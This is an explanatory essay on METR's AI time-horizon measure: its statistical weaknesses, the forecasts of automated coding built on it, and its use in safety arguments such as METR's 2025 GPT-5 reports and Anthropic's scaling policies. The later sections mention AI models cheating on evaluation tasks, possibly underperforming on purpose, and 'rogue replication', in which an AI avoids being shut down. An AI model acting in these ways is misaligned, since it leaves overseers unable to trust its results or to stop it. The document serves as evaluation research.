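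Nguyen and Fithian suggest checking any time horizon for two properties. The first, which they call predictiveness, is that human time helps predict which tasks an AI completes. Without it, a model's horizon could become much longer while its chance of success on tasks of either the old or the new length hardly changed. The second, which they call comparability, is that multiplying human time by a given factor adds the same difficulty everywhere on the scale.

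They check whether human time predicts a task's difficulty for AI, and whether doublings of human time are comparable, by plotting each task's AI difficulty against its human time. A reference line on the plot shows the slope at which human time would explain half the variation in difficulty. Human time is a good predictor where the fitted curve is at least that steep, as it is across METR's suite as a whole. It is a poor predictor between two and 30 minutes, where the curve is flatter. Because the steepness changes, a doubling of human time also doesn't add the same amount of difficulty everywhere on the curve.

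Another of their charts shows each AI's estimated chance of success on tasks of fixed lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours. The lines for four-minute and 15-minute tasks run close together, so an AI with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly better than one with a four-minute horizon at tasks of any length.

A flexible curve will nearly always fit the data it was fitted to better than a straight line will, so Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves on tasks that weren't used to fit them. They divided the 79 families of similar tasks into five groups, fitted the curves to four groups and predicted the results on the fifth, repeating this for each group. Both versions of their method predicted better than the straight line on all 12 measures they used, even though the straight line came from a version of METR's method that predicts better than the published one.

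Much of the improvement came from AI systems with horizons of two to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era. The new horizons for some of these systems fall outside METR's original confidence intervals. For most systems the improvement was too small to be sure of, and for the strongest ones the curves are nearly the same. So the flat stretch is a good reason to distrust horizons from 2023 and 2024, but it has little effect on recent ones.

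### Ability without hours

In the formula above, α already measures capability, and it has no time unit. Exam statisticians call it Rasch ability. Its steps are equal in a limited sense, because each extra point raises the log-odds of success by the same amount on every task.

Nguyen and Fithian stretched and shifted these abilities to match METR's scale, and almost reproduced METR's chart. The abilities accounted for 99.6% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons, and matched those horizons visibly better than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons did.

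The explanation is that the two methods convert ability into hours differently. An AI's horizon is the time a human needs for a task whose difficulty equals the AI's ability. METR relates difficulty to the logarithm of human time with a straight line, so the same difference in ability always multiplies the horizon by the same factor. Nguyen and Fithian use a curve, so the same difference in ability produces a larger difference in horizon where the curve is flat. But both methods estimate ability from results on the whole suite, whose tasks take humans from a few seconds to more than a day, so a bend that affects only the tasks between two and 30 minutes hardly changes that estimate.

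METR's chart may therefore be a better picture of ability than of time horizons. The spacing between models roughly matches their odds of success on the suite, so the chart is still useful for judging whether progress is steady. But the labels in minutes are unreliable in the middle, which weakens the claim that the chart measures human time. Nguyen and Fithian say that if the true relation is bent, the plotted quantity shouldn't be called a time horizon.

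### Lewis's objection

Equal steps in the odds of passing METR's tasks aren't necessarily equal steps in capability. Gregory Lewis, whose critique Nguyen and Fithian cite, argued in August 2026 that no measure of AI capability has equal steps.

Lewis points out that a measurement has to track the thing tested, and the thing tested has to track what people care about. Both relationships are close for a sprinter, since someone who runs 100 metres in half the time is about twice as fast. They are weaker for a mathematics test. A pupil who scores six out of ten is probably better at mathematics than one who scores four, but nobody would call that pupil 50% better. Lewis thinks every measure of AI is more like the mathematics test, in that it can rank models fairly well but can't show how much better one is than another.

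His best example uses METR's own measurements, which put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about five hours and Claude Opus 4.6's at about 12. If capability were proportional to hours, that step would be larger than all previous progress in AI, which is hard to believe. If we count doublings instead, the step is about a tenth of the progress since GPT-2, which is far more sensible.

Lewis also offers an explanation for the exponential curve. A slightly harder problem often takes the same person several times as long, so equal steps in difficulty become equal multiples of time. On METR's suite, models complete about six percentage points more of the tasks with each doubling of the horizon. Their scores could be rising steadily, and converting them to human hours would make the growth exponential. The curve would then partly reflect how human completion time increases with difficulty.

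This is a strong argument against treating the time horizon as a measure of intelligence. It does not refute the narrower claim that the tasks AI systems can complete are getting exponentially longer, which is true whatever the cause.

### An index with no unit

Lewis argues that METR's chart and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI publishes, show essentially the same picture of AI, because the logarithm of the horizon rises roughly in step with the index. The two seem to differ because the index rises in a nearly straight line while horizons curve sharply upwards.

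The index draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and no model has to take them all. If one model has taken benchmarks A and B and another has taken B and C, their results on B link the other two. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates models. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. Epoch AI estimates all three together from the scores, without using human time, release dates or computing power. It then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

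WeirdML and ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, have the same difficulty on this scale (145.4). A model has to gain about 35 points on the scale to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 to do so on ARC-AGI, because ARC-AGI separates models more sharply. The same rise in benchmark score can therefore reflect a large improvement on one test and a modest one on another, and the index corrects for this.

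Epoch AI's index covers far more kinds of work than METR's suite and doesn't require timing human baseliners. However, its scores have no meaning by themselves, as Epoch AI acknowledges. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but it adds that other things people care about may not rise in proportion. When the index launched, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon.

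The equal steps come from the assumed S-shaped curve. On that curve, going from 80% to 90% takes twice as large a gain in capability as going from 50% to 60%. If scores instead rose in a straight line from 0% to 100%, the two gains would be equal. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, tried both shapes. Both predicted scores about equally well, with an R² of 0.864 for the S-shape and 0.868 for the straight line. The data therefore can't determine which steps are equal, though Lewis accepts that the choice makes little difference to the overall shape of the chart.

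Lewis worries more about which benchmarks exist. Developers design benchmarks to separate the models of the day, so the tests change along with the models. Ho and colleagues found that the index had risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before, and METR found a similar acceleration in time horizons. Lewis suggests that both could reflect a change in the tests. Reasoning models arrived at about the same time as a wave of benchmarks for multi-step reasoning, and the newer benchmarks separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. He calls this evidence far from conclusive, because benchmarks could have become sharper without distorting the index. Still, the possibility makes agreement between the index and the time horizon weaker confirmation than it appears.

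Lewis's argument is strongest if a scale must either have equal steps or only rank things. Larroulet Philippi (2021), in *On Measurement Scales*, argues that this division is too crude. A researcher may know that the steps are unequal but that none is three times as large as another, which is often enough to draw a conclusion.

The doubling time for AI time horizons has reportedly fallen from seven months to 3.6, or from about 1.7 doublings a year to about 3.3. Progress has therefore sped up unless recent doublings represent only about half as much progress as earlier ones, or less. So large a drop is unlikely if progress means success on METR's suite, because horizons closely match Rasch ability. Nobody has measured how much a doubling adds to usefulness or danger.

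### How the fitted curve moves the answer

Even when measured in hours, the size of the latest steps depends on the curve METR fits. In a technical note from March 2026, METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon with about a dozen alternatives. The results differed by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and about two at 80%.

METR's usual curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models sometimes fail them. Because the curve gives these failures a probability near zero, even one has a strong effect on the fit. The calculation flattens the whole curve to make the failure more probable. This raises the 50% horizon, because a flatter curve stays above 50% for longer tasks, and lowers the 80% horizon.

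Better results on short tasks can lower a model's 50% horizon. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. The same change made little difference to other models' 50% horizons, probably because Opus 4.6 was closest to the end of the suite, where there were few long tasks to constrain the fitted curve. The drop removes about 0.4 of a doubling from Opus 4.6's apparent gain over Opus 4.5.

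A curve with the same slope for every AI gave the best predictions for held-out tasks. This version, which Nguyen and Fithian used for comparison, gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of a little over eight hours. A common slope also makes gains in ability easier to interpret. If each AI has its own slope, two curves can cross, so that one AI is better at short tasks and the other at long ones, and neither is more capable overall.

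METR said in January 2026 that it had kept the simpler method because it wanted people to be able to understand the calculation and had too few tasks to estimate a much more complicated curve. METR tried flexible curves in the March note, but they predicted held-out tasks less well than the curve with a common slope. Nguyen and Fithian think this was because METR fitted a separate flexible curve for each AI, whereas they used all 26 systems to find one shared shape.

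The choice of tasks can matter even more than the choice of curve. When METR left out the small share of tasks it had made public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, to about seven hours. Almost all of the difference came from a few machine learning research problems on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these problems, and METR thinks the results are genuine. A few tasks can therefore change the longest measured horizons by most of a doubling.

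Most of these changes stay within METR's published intervals, and they affect older AI models less. The long rise in horizons is therefore fairly secure, but the last one or two increases are not. How to fit the trend over time is a separate problem. According to *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, four reasonable statistical models fit the data equally well and give similar estimates for the past, but widely different forecasts.

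### Is a familiar unit worth the trouble?

METR defends the time horizon as an intuitive measure of AI capability compared with humans. People know roughly what a four-hour job is, even if they have never heard of log-odds. On this view, unequal steps are acceptable because readers can picture the number.

The strongest support for this comes from Ho and colleagues, who built the alternative. They found it unclear what GPT-5's original capability score of about 2.6 meant. They first suggested measuring progress in jumps the size of the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but saw that few people could say what a model two jumps further on would be able to do. So they converted their scores into METR's horizons, with an R² of 0.85. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* tried adding human reference levels to the scale instead, but found that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for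 AI models, which makes it hard to justify a single axis for both.

Hours are also easier to misuse than an abstract score of 150, because they are familiar and people are tempted to do arithmetic with them. METR warns against concluding that AI can do twice as much of a job when its horizon doubles. An AI with twice the horizon might need help half as often, but its failures would probably be more complicated and take people longer to fix.

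Hours are therefore better for describing how capable an AI is than how fast it is improving. The claim that an AI usually completes software tasks that take a professional a day is clear even if each doubling of hours isn't the same amount of progress. To judge the rate of improvement, it is safer to track success rates at a few fixed task lengths, as Nguyen and Fithian do in one of their charts, or to use ability scores. Both can be published alongside the familiar time horizon.

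Such checks become more necessary as evaluators add longer tasks. The suite that Nguyen and Fithian studied stops at about 30 hours, and difficulty may not keep rising in a straight line beyond that. If the curve flattens again between a week and three months, a small improvement in AI systems could raise horizons from a week to three months. If it steepens, horizons could seem to stall while AI systems keep improving as fast as before.

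## What happens to forecasts built on hours?

Forecasters use the time horizon to estimate when AI will be able to complete much longer tasks, such as a month of work. The calculation needs a current horizon, a doubling time and a target:

months until the target = doubling time × log₂(target / current horizon)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings left. METR's usual target is 167 hours, a month of full-time work. Faisal reports horizons of about a working week for recent models, so the starting point is about 40 hours. The target is 4.2 times as long, or 2.06 doublings away. That would take about seven months at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, and about 14 months at the original doubling time of seven months. Counting from METR's update of 20 November 2026, AI would reach a one-month horizon in about July 2027 at the faster rate or February 2028 at the slower one.

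If the true starting point is half or twice as long, the dates change as follows:

| Current horizon | Doublings to 167 hours | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 3.06 | 11 months | 21 months |
| 40 hours | 2.06 | 7 months | 14 months |
| 80 hours | 1.06 | 4 months | 7 months |

A twofold error in the starting point moves the forecast date by one doubling time, however distant the target, but an error in the doubling time moves the date more for distant targets. Going from a horizon of 40 hours to one of 125 working years takes 12.6 doublings, which is just under four years at the faster rate and more than seven at the slower one.

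These dates are for 50% success. Since 80% horizons have been four to six times shorter, an 80% chance of completing a month-long task would come 2 to 2.6 doublings later, or seven to nine months at the faster rate.

METR's 2025 paper extended the long-run trend to forecast a horizon of 167 hours in 2030. One of its main authors wrote for METR in January 2026 that this forecast and the slope behind it mattered more than any single model's horizon, and thought the paper had done well on both. The slope has since become much steeper. METR had noted in 2025 that a line fitted only to models from 2024 onwards would reach 167 hours about two and a half years sooner, and that earlier date now looks like the better forecast.

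### From hours to an automated coder

To forecast an event such as the full automation of programming, forecasters have to decide what horizon it would require. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described superhuman AI arriving within a few years. They considered 2027 the most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later. They had nearly finished the scenario when METR published its chart, but the forecast behind the scenario extends METR's trend. It allows for a doubling time of about four months, for later doublings to come faster, and for AI to speed up research before it can replace programmers.

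The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, published a new model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, in December 2025. One of its milestones is the Automated Coder, an AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model projects effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, and relates it to time horizons. The forecaster chooses the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, and the model calculates when effective compute will be high enough to reach it. The new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model, largely because it assumed less help from AI before that point.

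The required horizon is a matter of judgement. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo cut his requirement from an 80% horizon of three years to one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This removed 1.6 doublings from his forecast. He also shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), these and other changes moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

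Jonas Moss, who reanalysed METR's data, used a far longer requirement of 125 years as an example. That is seven doublings more than one year, which would add more than two years to the forecast at four months per doubling.

### If each doubling is easier than the last

The model also has a parameter, *d*, for how much harder or easier each doubling is than the one before. If *d* is 1, every doubling takes the same effort and growth is exponential. If *d* is 0.92, each doubling takes 92% as much effort as the last. In calendar time, a first doubling of 3.6 months would be followed by one of 3.3 months, then one of three months, and so on. The total time for *n* doublings is:

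3.6 × (1 − 0.92ⁿ) / (1 − 0.92)

As *n* grows, 0.92ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 3.6/0.08, or 45 months. The horizon would become infinite on a definite date. Starting from 40 hours, different values of *d* give these waiting times in months:

| *d* | One month of work | One year | 125 years | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 7 | 14 | 21 | 24 |
| 0.92 | 7 | 17 | 29 | 45 |
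| 1 | 7 | 20 | 45 | never |
| 1.08 | 8 | 24 | 74 | never |

This is simpler than the AI Futures model, which applies *d* to effective compute and lets AI speed up research. But it shows the trouble with *d*, which dominates forecasts for very long tasks but hardly affects forecasts for month-long ones. We would therefore learn little about *d* even from an accurate forecast for month-long tasks.

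According to the METR author, plausible values of *d* in the full model give dates for the first automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* reports that changing *d* from 0.92 to 1 also moved the model's default date for superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects to this sensitivity and proposes a model with eight parameters instead of 33. A simpler model is easier to check, but the date it predicts also depends on assumptions about how AI will affect research.

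### Must the horizon become infinite?

The main reason for setting *d* below 1 is an argument from Kwa and colleagues in METR's original paper. An AI that could do everything skilled people can do, at least as well, would have an infinite horizon, because it would not fall behind them at any task length. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is ever built, horizons must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

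A related argument is that if an AI can do tasks only up to a certain length, it presumably lacks some skill that longer tasks need. Going from an hour's work to a day's may take many new skills, but going from ten years' work to 160 seems to take few. An AI that gained skills at a steady pace would then get through the later doublings of task length more quickly.

However, the infinity depends on what the horizon measures. METR's horizon is based on whether an AI completes tasks, and people often fail at very long tasks too. METR times only successful attempts, so a task rated at ten years might be one that most experts would never finish. An AI that completed half of such tasks could be better than any person and still have a finite horizon.

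In chess, the thinking time a grandmaster needed to beat the best program rose for years and then became effectively infinite, because no amount of thinking was enough. Human thinking time had stopped being a usable measure of the programs, even though they hadn't suddenly improved at that point.

Even if the argument is right and growth must speed up before AI matches people at everything, the speed-up could happen next year or in 2045, so the argument alone doesn't bring any date forward. Someone who thinks a one-year horizon is enough for an automated coder needs a separate reason to expect that horizon sooner, such as evidence that AI is already speeding up research.

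### Four curves that fit the same data

Moss tested whether METR's measurements could settle the matter. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, he fitted four growth curves to results from the January 2026 suite. One was a steady exponential, two could accelerate, and one levelled off. All four fitted about equally well, but the forecasts differed:

| Growth curve | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
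|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law, which accelerated when fitted | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic, which accelerates faster | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

The dates are averages. The 95% interval for the 125-year horizon runs from June 2031 to October 2033 under the steady exponential and from July 2028 to March 2032 under the quadratic. Moss thinks even these intervals are too narrow, because they are calculated as if the human times were exact.

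A METR researcher replied that results going back to GPT-2 would probably favour a steady exponential or a slight acceleration. Moss added the older models, and the curves still fitted about equally well. He also tried a curve on which the horizon becomes infinite at a particular date, but the data barely changed his initial estimate of that date.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* recounts how a Wharton team fitted several curves to METR's chart in early 2026 and predicted a slowdown, but the next model released didn't fit the prediction. One new model can cast doubt on a forecast of a slowdown, but telling steady growth from mild acceleration takes many accurate measurements at long task lengths, and METR has few of those.

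### How few long tasks there were

During 2025 the best horizons rose from about one hour to nearly five. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours. Just six of them were longer than two hours, and most of those were cybersecurity contests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on roughly 60% of the tasks between one and two hours and none of those between two and four, which helped bring its horizon down to 59 minutes. Solving one or two more would have raised it considerably. A company could also have raised its models' horizons by training them on cybersecurity, since METR had published descriptions of the tasks.

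Fourteen tasks are too few to rank two models released a month apart, but the long-run trend doesn't depend on them alone. One commenter estimated each model's horizon without METR's success curve, using mainly tasks of about the relevant length. This gave wider intervals but a similar overall trend.

Adding more long tasks helps narrow the uncertainty. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more in January 2026, the top of Claude Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. In a forecast, that reduces the possible error on that side from 2.1 doublings to 1.2.

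But most of the added tasks had only estimated human times. A statistician who works with METR recalled hearing that, on some tasks that had also been timed, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the real time. Errors like these tend to inflate the 50% horizons of the strongest models. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting for them could lower those horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 60%. At the latest doubling time, a 30% cut would delay a forecast by about two months, and a 60% cut by about five.

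### A forecast that lasted two months

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be about 24 hours. She gave a 20% chance that it would be under 15 hours and a 20% chance of over 40. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a little under 20 hours by December, and she raised that to 24 because growth might have sped up.

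In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Opus 4.6 had come out two and a half months after the previous leader, so the apparent doubling time was about two months. METR's interval was too wide to show that progress had been that fast. Cotra gave more weight to individual results. Opus 4.6 had at least sometimes solved 14 of the suite's 19 software tasks rated at more than eight hours. She no longer thought it plausible that AI would fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. In March she guessed that the true horizon on such software tasks would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

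METR's November reading of about a working week is at the top of her January range and well below her March guess. The new suite has more open-ended tasks, though, so the reading doesn't cleanly test either forecast. Her January method was sound, but its central estimate was too low, mainly because it relied on a slow long-run trend. In March, she may have overcorrected in response to one very uncertain reading.

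### Projects that can be split up

Cotra also doubts that the time horizon will mean much beyond a few weeks, because longer projects are easier to divide. People can hardly divide a one-hour debugging job. They can divide a day's work on a simple browser game, but the pieces keep affecting one another and a single programmer may well be quickest. In a month-long project, one person can build the checkout page of an online shop while another builds the stock system. Projects that would take one person years nearly always get divided among a team.

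METR doesn't count work as long if people can do the pieces in parallel, so a year-long project that splits into two-week pieces should count as much closer to a two-week task. If most long projects split this way, an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to work on projects of any size, with some copies planning and others carrying out the pieces. Going from 40 hours to 80 takes only one doubling, but doing tasks reliably means succeeding more than half the time. A horizon of 80 hours at 80% success would be three to 3.6 doublings away, or roughly a year at the latest rate.

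Cotra thinks dividing a long project into separate pieces probably won't work completely. Someone has to define each piece clearly enough that a person who knows only that piece can finish it, and that might take two months for a six-month project. But AI agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed plans and records than people do.

Her METR colleague Tom Cunningham has proposed measuring a task by the calendar time a large team would need. So far this "team time" has been close to the time one person needs, because METR's tasks were mostly shorter than about 20 hours. For longer tasks, the two could differ widely. In an invented example, a team needs 80 hours for a project that would take one person 170 hours, and 160 hours for one that would take a person 2,000. For an AI that progressed from the first project to the second, the horizon would have grown by one doubling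 in team time but about 3.6 doublings in solo time, so progress that was steady in team time would look like a sudden acceleration on METR's chart.

Team time would therefore give one reason to expect faster-than-exponential growth even if the pace of AI progress stayed the same. It would be hard to measure, since METR already struggles to pay individuals for long tasks, and the result would depend on the team's size and how well its members worked together. The METR author also notes that people on a three-year project get feedback from managers and colleagues, while METR's tasks are self-contained, so it isn't clear how much help an AI with a "three-year horizon" would be allowed.

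### Forecasting without hours

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project stopped relying on horizons alone. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) concedes that the method had "huge weaknesses", including the possibility that no finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. The group gave most weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies.

The arithmetic for uplift is much the same as for horizons. The gain from AI is uplift minus one, and the simplest version of the method assumes this gain doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's central estimates were a current uplift of two, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The gain therefore has to grow from one to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Raising the target to 32, the full model's typical value, adds less than four months. The target matters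 much less than it does with horizons, but the starting point matters more. Starting from an uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly the lowest plausible value, it would take 44 months to reach 20.

The most recent forecasts give much earlier dates. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive August forecast had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by then.

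They now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. At this milestone, which comes after the automated coder, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. When they kept only the runs of their model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median date was February 2027. Their simpler extrapolations, which use measures such as employees' reported speed-up and AI's skill at choosing experiments, give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

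Giving up hours hasn't made the forecasts stable. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave even odds of reaching this milestone before 2029. Less than three months later, all of them thought 2027 likely. The biggest reason was METR's estimate for one company, which METR said could be anywhere from 1.3 to three times the historical rate.

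## How have hours been used to judge whether a model is dangerous?

Besides forecasting with time horizons, evaluators have used them to argue that a model is still too limited to cause a catastrophe. METR argued this way about two OpenAI models in 2025, and Anthropic had put a related test into its safety policy the year before. The argument runs as follows:

1. To cause a particular harm, an AI would have to complete certain work.
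2. That work would take skilled people at least *H* hours.
3. The model's time horizon is far below *H*.
4. So the model can't yet cause the harm.

### What has to be true

The argument fails if an AI can cause the same harm in an easier way. It also fails if the work splits into short pieces, because then only the longest piece that can't be split matters.

Nobody has timed skilled people on most of the relevant work, such as keeping an AI running while the authorities try to shut it down. An expert therefore has to guess *H* for the quickest version of the job.

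The measured horizon has to reflect what the model can do, so the evaluator must have given it good tools and the model must not have underperformed on purpose. A horizon measured on software tasks also has to match the model's horizon on the harmful work, or at least not understate it.

How far below *H* the horizon needs to be depends on how much risk is acceptable. On METR's typical success curve (a β of 0.6), the chance of success falls slowly:

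| *H* compared with the horizon | One attempt succeeds | At least one of ten independent attempts succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times as long | 23% | 93% |
| 10 times as long | 12% | 72% |
| 100 times as long | 2% | 17% |

The figures in the last column are probably too high, since a model that fails a task once tends to fail it again. An AI also may not get ten attempts if people notice the first failure. But a horizon of a tenth of *H* is clearly not enough to show that a model can't do something.

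Finally, the conclusion covers only the model the evaluator tested. Companies keep improving their models and use new ones internally before releasing them, so a useful safety argument also has to cover the models they will have some months later.

### METR's two reports in 2025

METR measured GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025. It concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to be dangerous, where "incremental" meant an improvement no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5. This reasoning was partly circular because it assumed a limit on how much the models would improve. In its November report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR instead asked what OpenAI's models might be able to do within six months.

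Both reports considered two threats, which METR saw as likely steps toward an AI takeover. One was AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold. The other was "rogue replication", in which an AI gets the money and computers it needs to run independently and avoids being shut down.

To estimate the worst case, METR resampled its data many times and extended the trend from each sample. It allowed for OpenAI having had an equally capable model 60 days before the release. It then took a value that only 2.5% of the projections exceeded. The resulting figures were:

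| | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, measured | 2 hours 42 minutes |
| Top of its confidence interval | 5 hours 50 minutes |
| Worst case for April 2026 | 13 hours 25 minutes |
| Upper limit allowing for other ways of extending the trend | 20 hours |
| Needed for either threat | more than 20 hours, with no figure given |

The upper limit was about seven times the measured horizon. METR judged that even a model at that limit could not carry out either threat, but it never said what horizon would be enough, so the second premise had no numerical threshold.

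METR based its reasoning about research on how programmers work. If people have to check an AI's code, and checking takes more than a tenth as long as writing it would have, the speed-up stays below tenfold even if the AI writes instantly. A tenfold speed-up therefore requires an AI that can do nearly all the engineering with little supervision. METR expected 80% horizons to be about a quarter as long as 50% horizons, so an AI with a 50% horizon at the 20-hour limit would still fail one in five tasks that take people about five hours.

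METR thought rogue replication would require an AI to carry out much more complex operations reliably while police and fraud investigators looked for it. METR also thought its benchmark made agents look more capable than they were. Agents that solved hour-long coding problems had made catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine or organizing a simple party.

These reasons are sensible, but they are mostly judgements about reliability and real-world conditions. The time horizon gave METR a measured starting point and a trend to extend, but METR needed other evidence for the rest of the argument.

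METR checked the starting point in several ways. It found 14 runs in which the model had cheated, and it counted them as failures. Counting them as successes and also dropping seven faulty tasks would have raised the horizon to about five and a quarter hours. METR also had the model and an earlier version of it attempt two software projects that METR thought would take a person more than 20 hours, and all ten attempts failed. A search of 81 records that included the model's reasoning found no sign that the model was deliberately underperforming. But METR also relied on assurances from OpenAI that it had not verified, including one that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities.

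### How models used up the margin

OpenAI's models stayed within METR's worst-case projection for April 2026. METR measured them at roughly six hours early that year. Claude Opus 4.6 came much closer to the worst case in February, at about 12 hours, but METR had made the projection for OpenAI, so Anthropic's model didn't refute it. The uncertainty interval for Opus 4.6 went up to 66 hours, however, so METR's measurements couldn't rule out a time horizon above 20 hours.

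Faisal reports that by November 2026 the best models had horizons of about a working week. That is twice the 20-hour limit and about 15 times the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a year earlier, though METR changed its task suite during that year.

Nobody can make the 2025 argument about these models, but that doesn't mean the models can replicate on their own or speed up research tenfold. METR had said only that 20 hours was too short for either. Without a value for *H*, a long horizon removes a reason for reassurance but isn't enough to show that a model is dangerous.

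In its progress report for the summer of 2025, METR (2025) had warned that extending its approach to much more capable models would take considerable work. Its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, published in November 2026, relied mainly on different evidence: the model's performance on one research task, a contest to train a small language model quickly, along with a questionnaire and an interview at Anthropic (METR, 2026). METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but wasn't certain.

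METR's plans for future assessments also focus less on single models. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes to study incidents inside AI companies and how much AI speeds up the companies' progress. It also addresses whether a company's own agents could do serious harm without getting caught, which depends on the company's monitoring as well as the agents' abilities.

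### Anthropic's checkpoint in hours

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect that October, set a checkpoint for models that could autonomously do "a wide range of 2-8 hour software engineering tasks". The hours are the time a human expert in the field would need, according to an appendix. The tasks had to be advanced and of a kind that could be precursors to self-replication or automated AI research.

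Anthropic set the checkpoint well below the capability it was worried about, which was a model that could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at the company or dramatically speed up AI progress. If a model couldn't do the two-to-eight-hour tasks, Anthropic would consider the larger capability ruled out. Once a model could do them, Anthropic would test for the larger capability directly and specify the safeguards it required. By then, Anthropic also aimed to have stronger protection against theft of its models in place or nearly in place. The policy didn't require a pause at the checkpoint.

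Using hours to set a checkpoint is more careful than using them to name the horizon at which a catastrophe becomes possible, because the checkpoint only has to come early enough. But the policy didn't give a success rate, so two reasonable readings of it could put the checkpoint more than a year apart. One reading is that a model has to do two-hour tasks about half the time, which GPT-5 could do in August 2025 on METR's scale. Another is that it has to do eight-hour tasks 80% of the time. That would take a 50% horizon of roughly 32 to 80 hours, since 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons in METR's original study and seven to ten times shorter for some leading models of early 2026. The best models of November 2026 had 50% horizons of about 40 hours, still in the lower part of that range.

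### From task length to the pace of progress

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, does not use human hours in its threshold for automated research. A company's models cross the threshold if they can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. They also cross it if AI capabilities start improving at double the previous rate, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research, and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

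The baseline is the fastest progress Anthropic saw over at least three model generations before AI contributed much to research. The 2024 policy, which also had a checkpoint measured in hours, already counted two years of normal progress in one year as a dramatic acceleration.

According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 risk report that its most concrete task-based tests had begun to "saturate", so they no longer measured all the improvement in its models.

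Doubling the rate of progress is a much higher bar than doubling each researcher's output. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two years' progress in one would be an 81-fold gain. If computing power still grew only threefold, algorithmic efficiency would have to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one.

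Cotra (2026) extends this in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as people's work. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments stays the same, researchers have to work four times as fast to double the rate of discovery, and nine times as fast to triple it. Cotra adds that ideas get harder to find as research advances, and estimates a speed-up of perhaps ten times for researchers at Anthropic.

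Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12 times, which seems to support this estimate, though Cotra calls it very uncertain and such surveys are weak evidence. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) criticized the company's staff survey for its small sample and framing, and noted that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

### What each rule can miss

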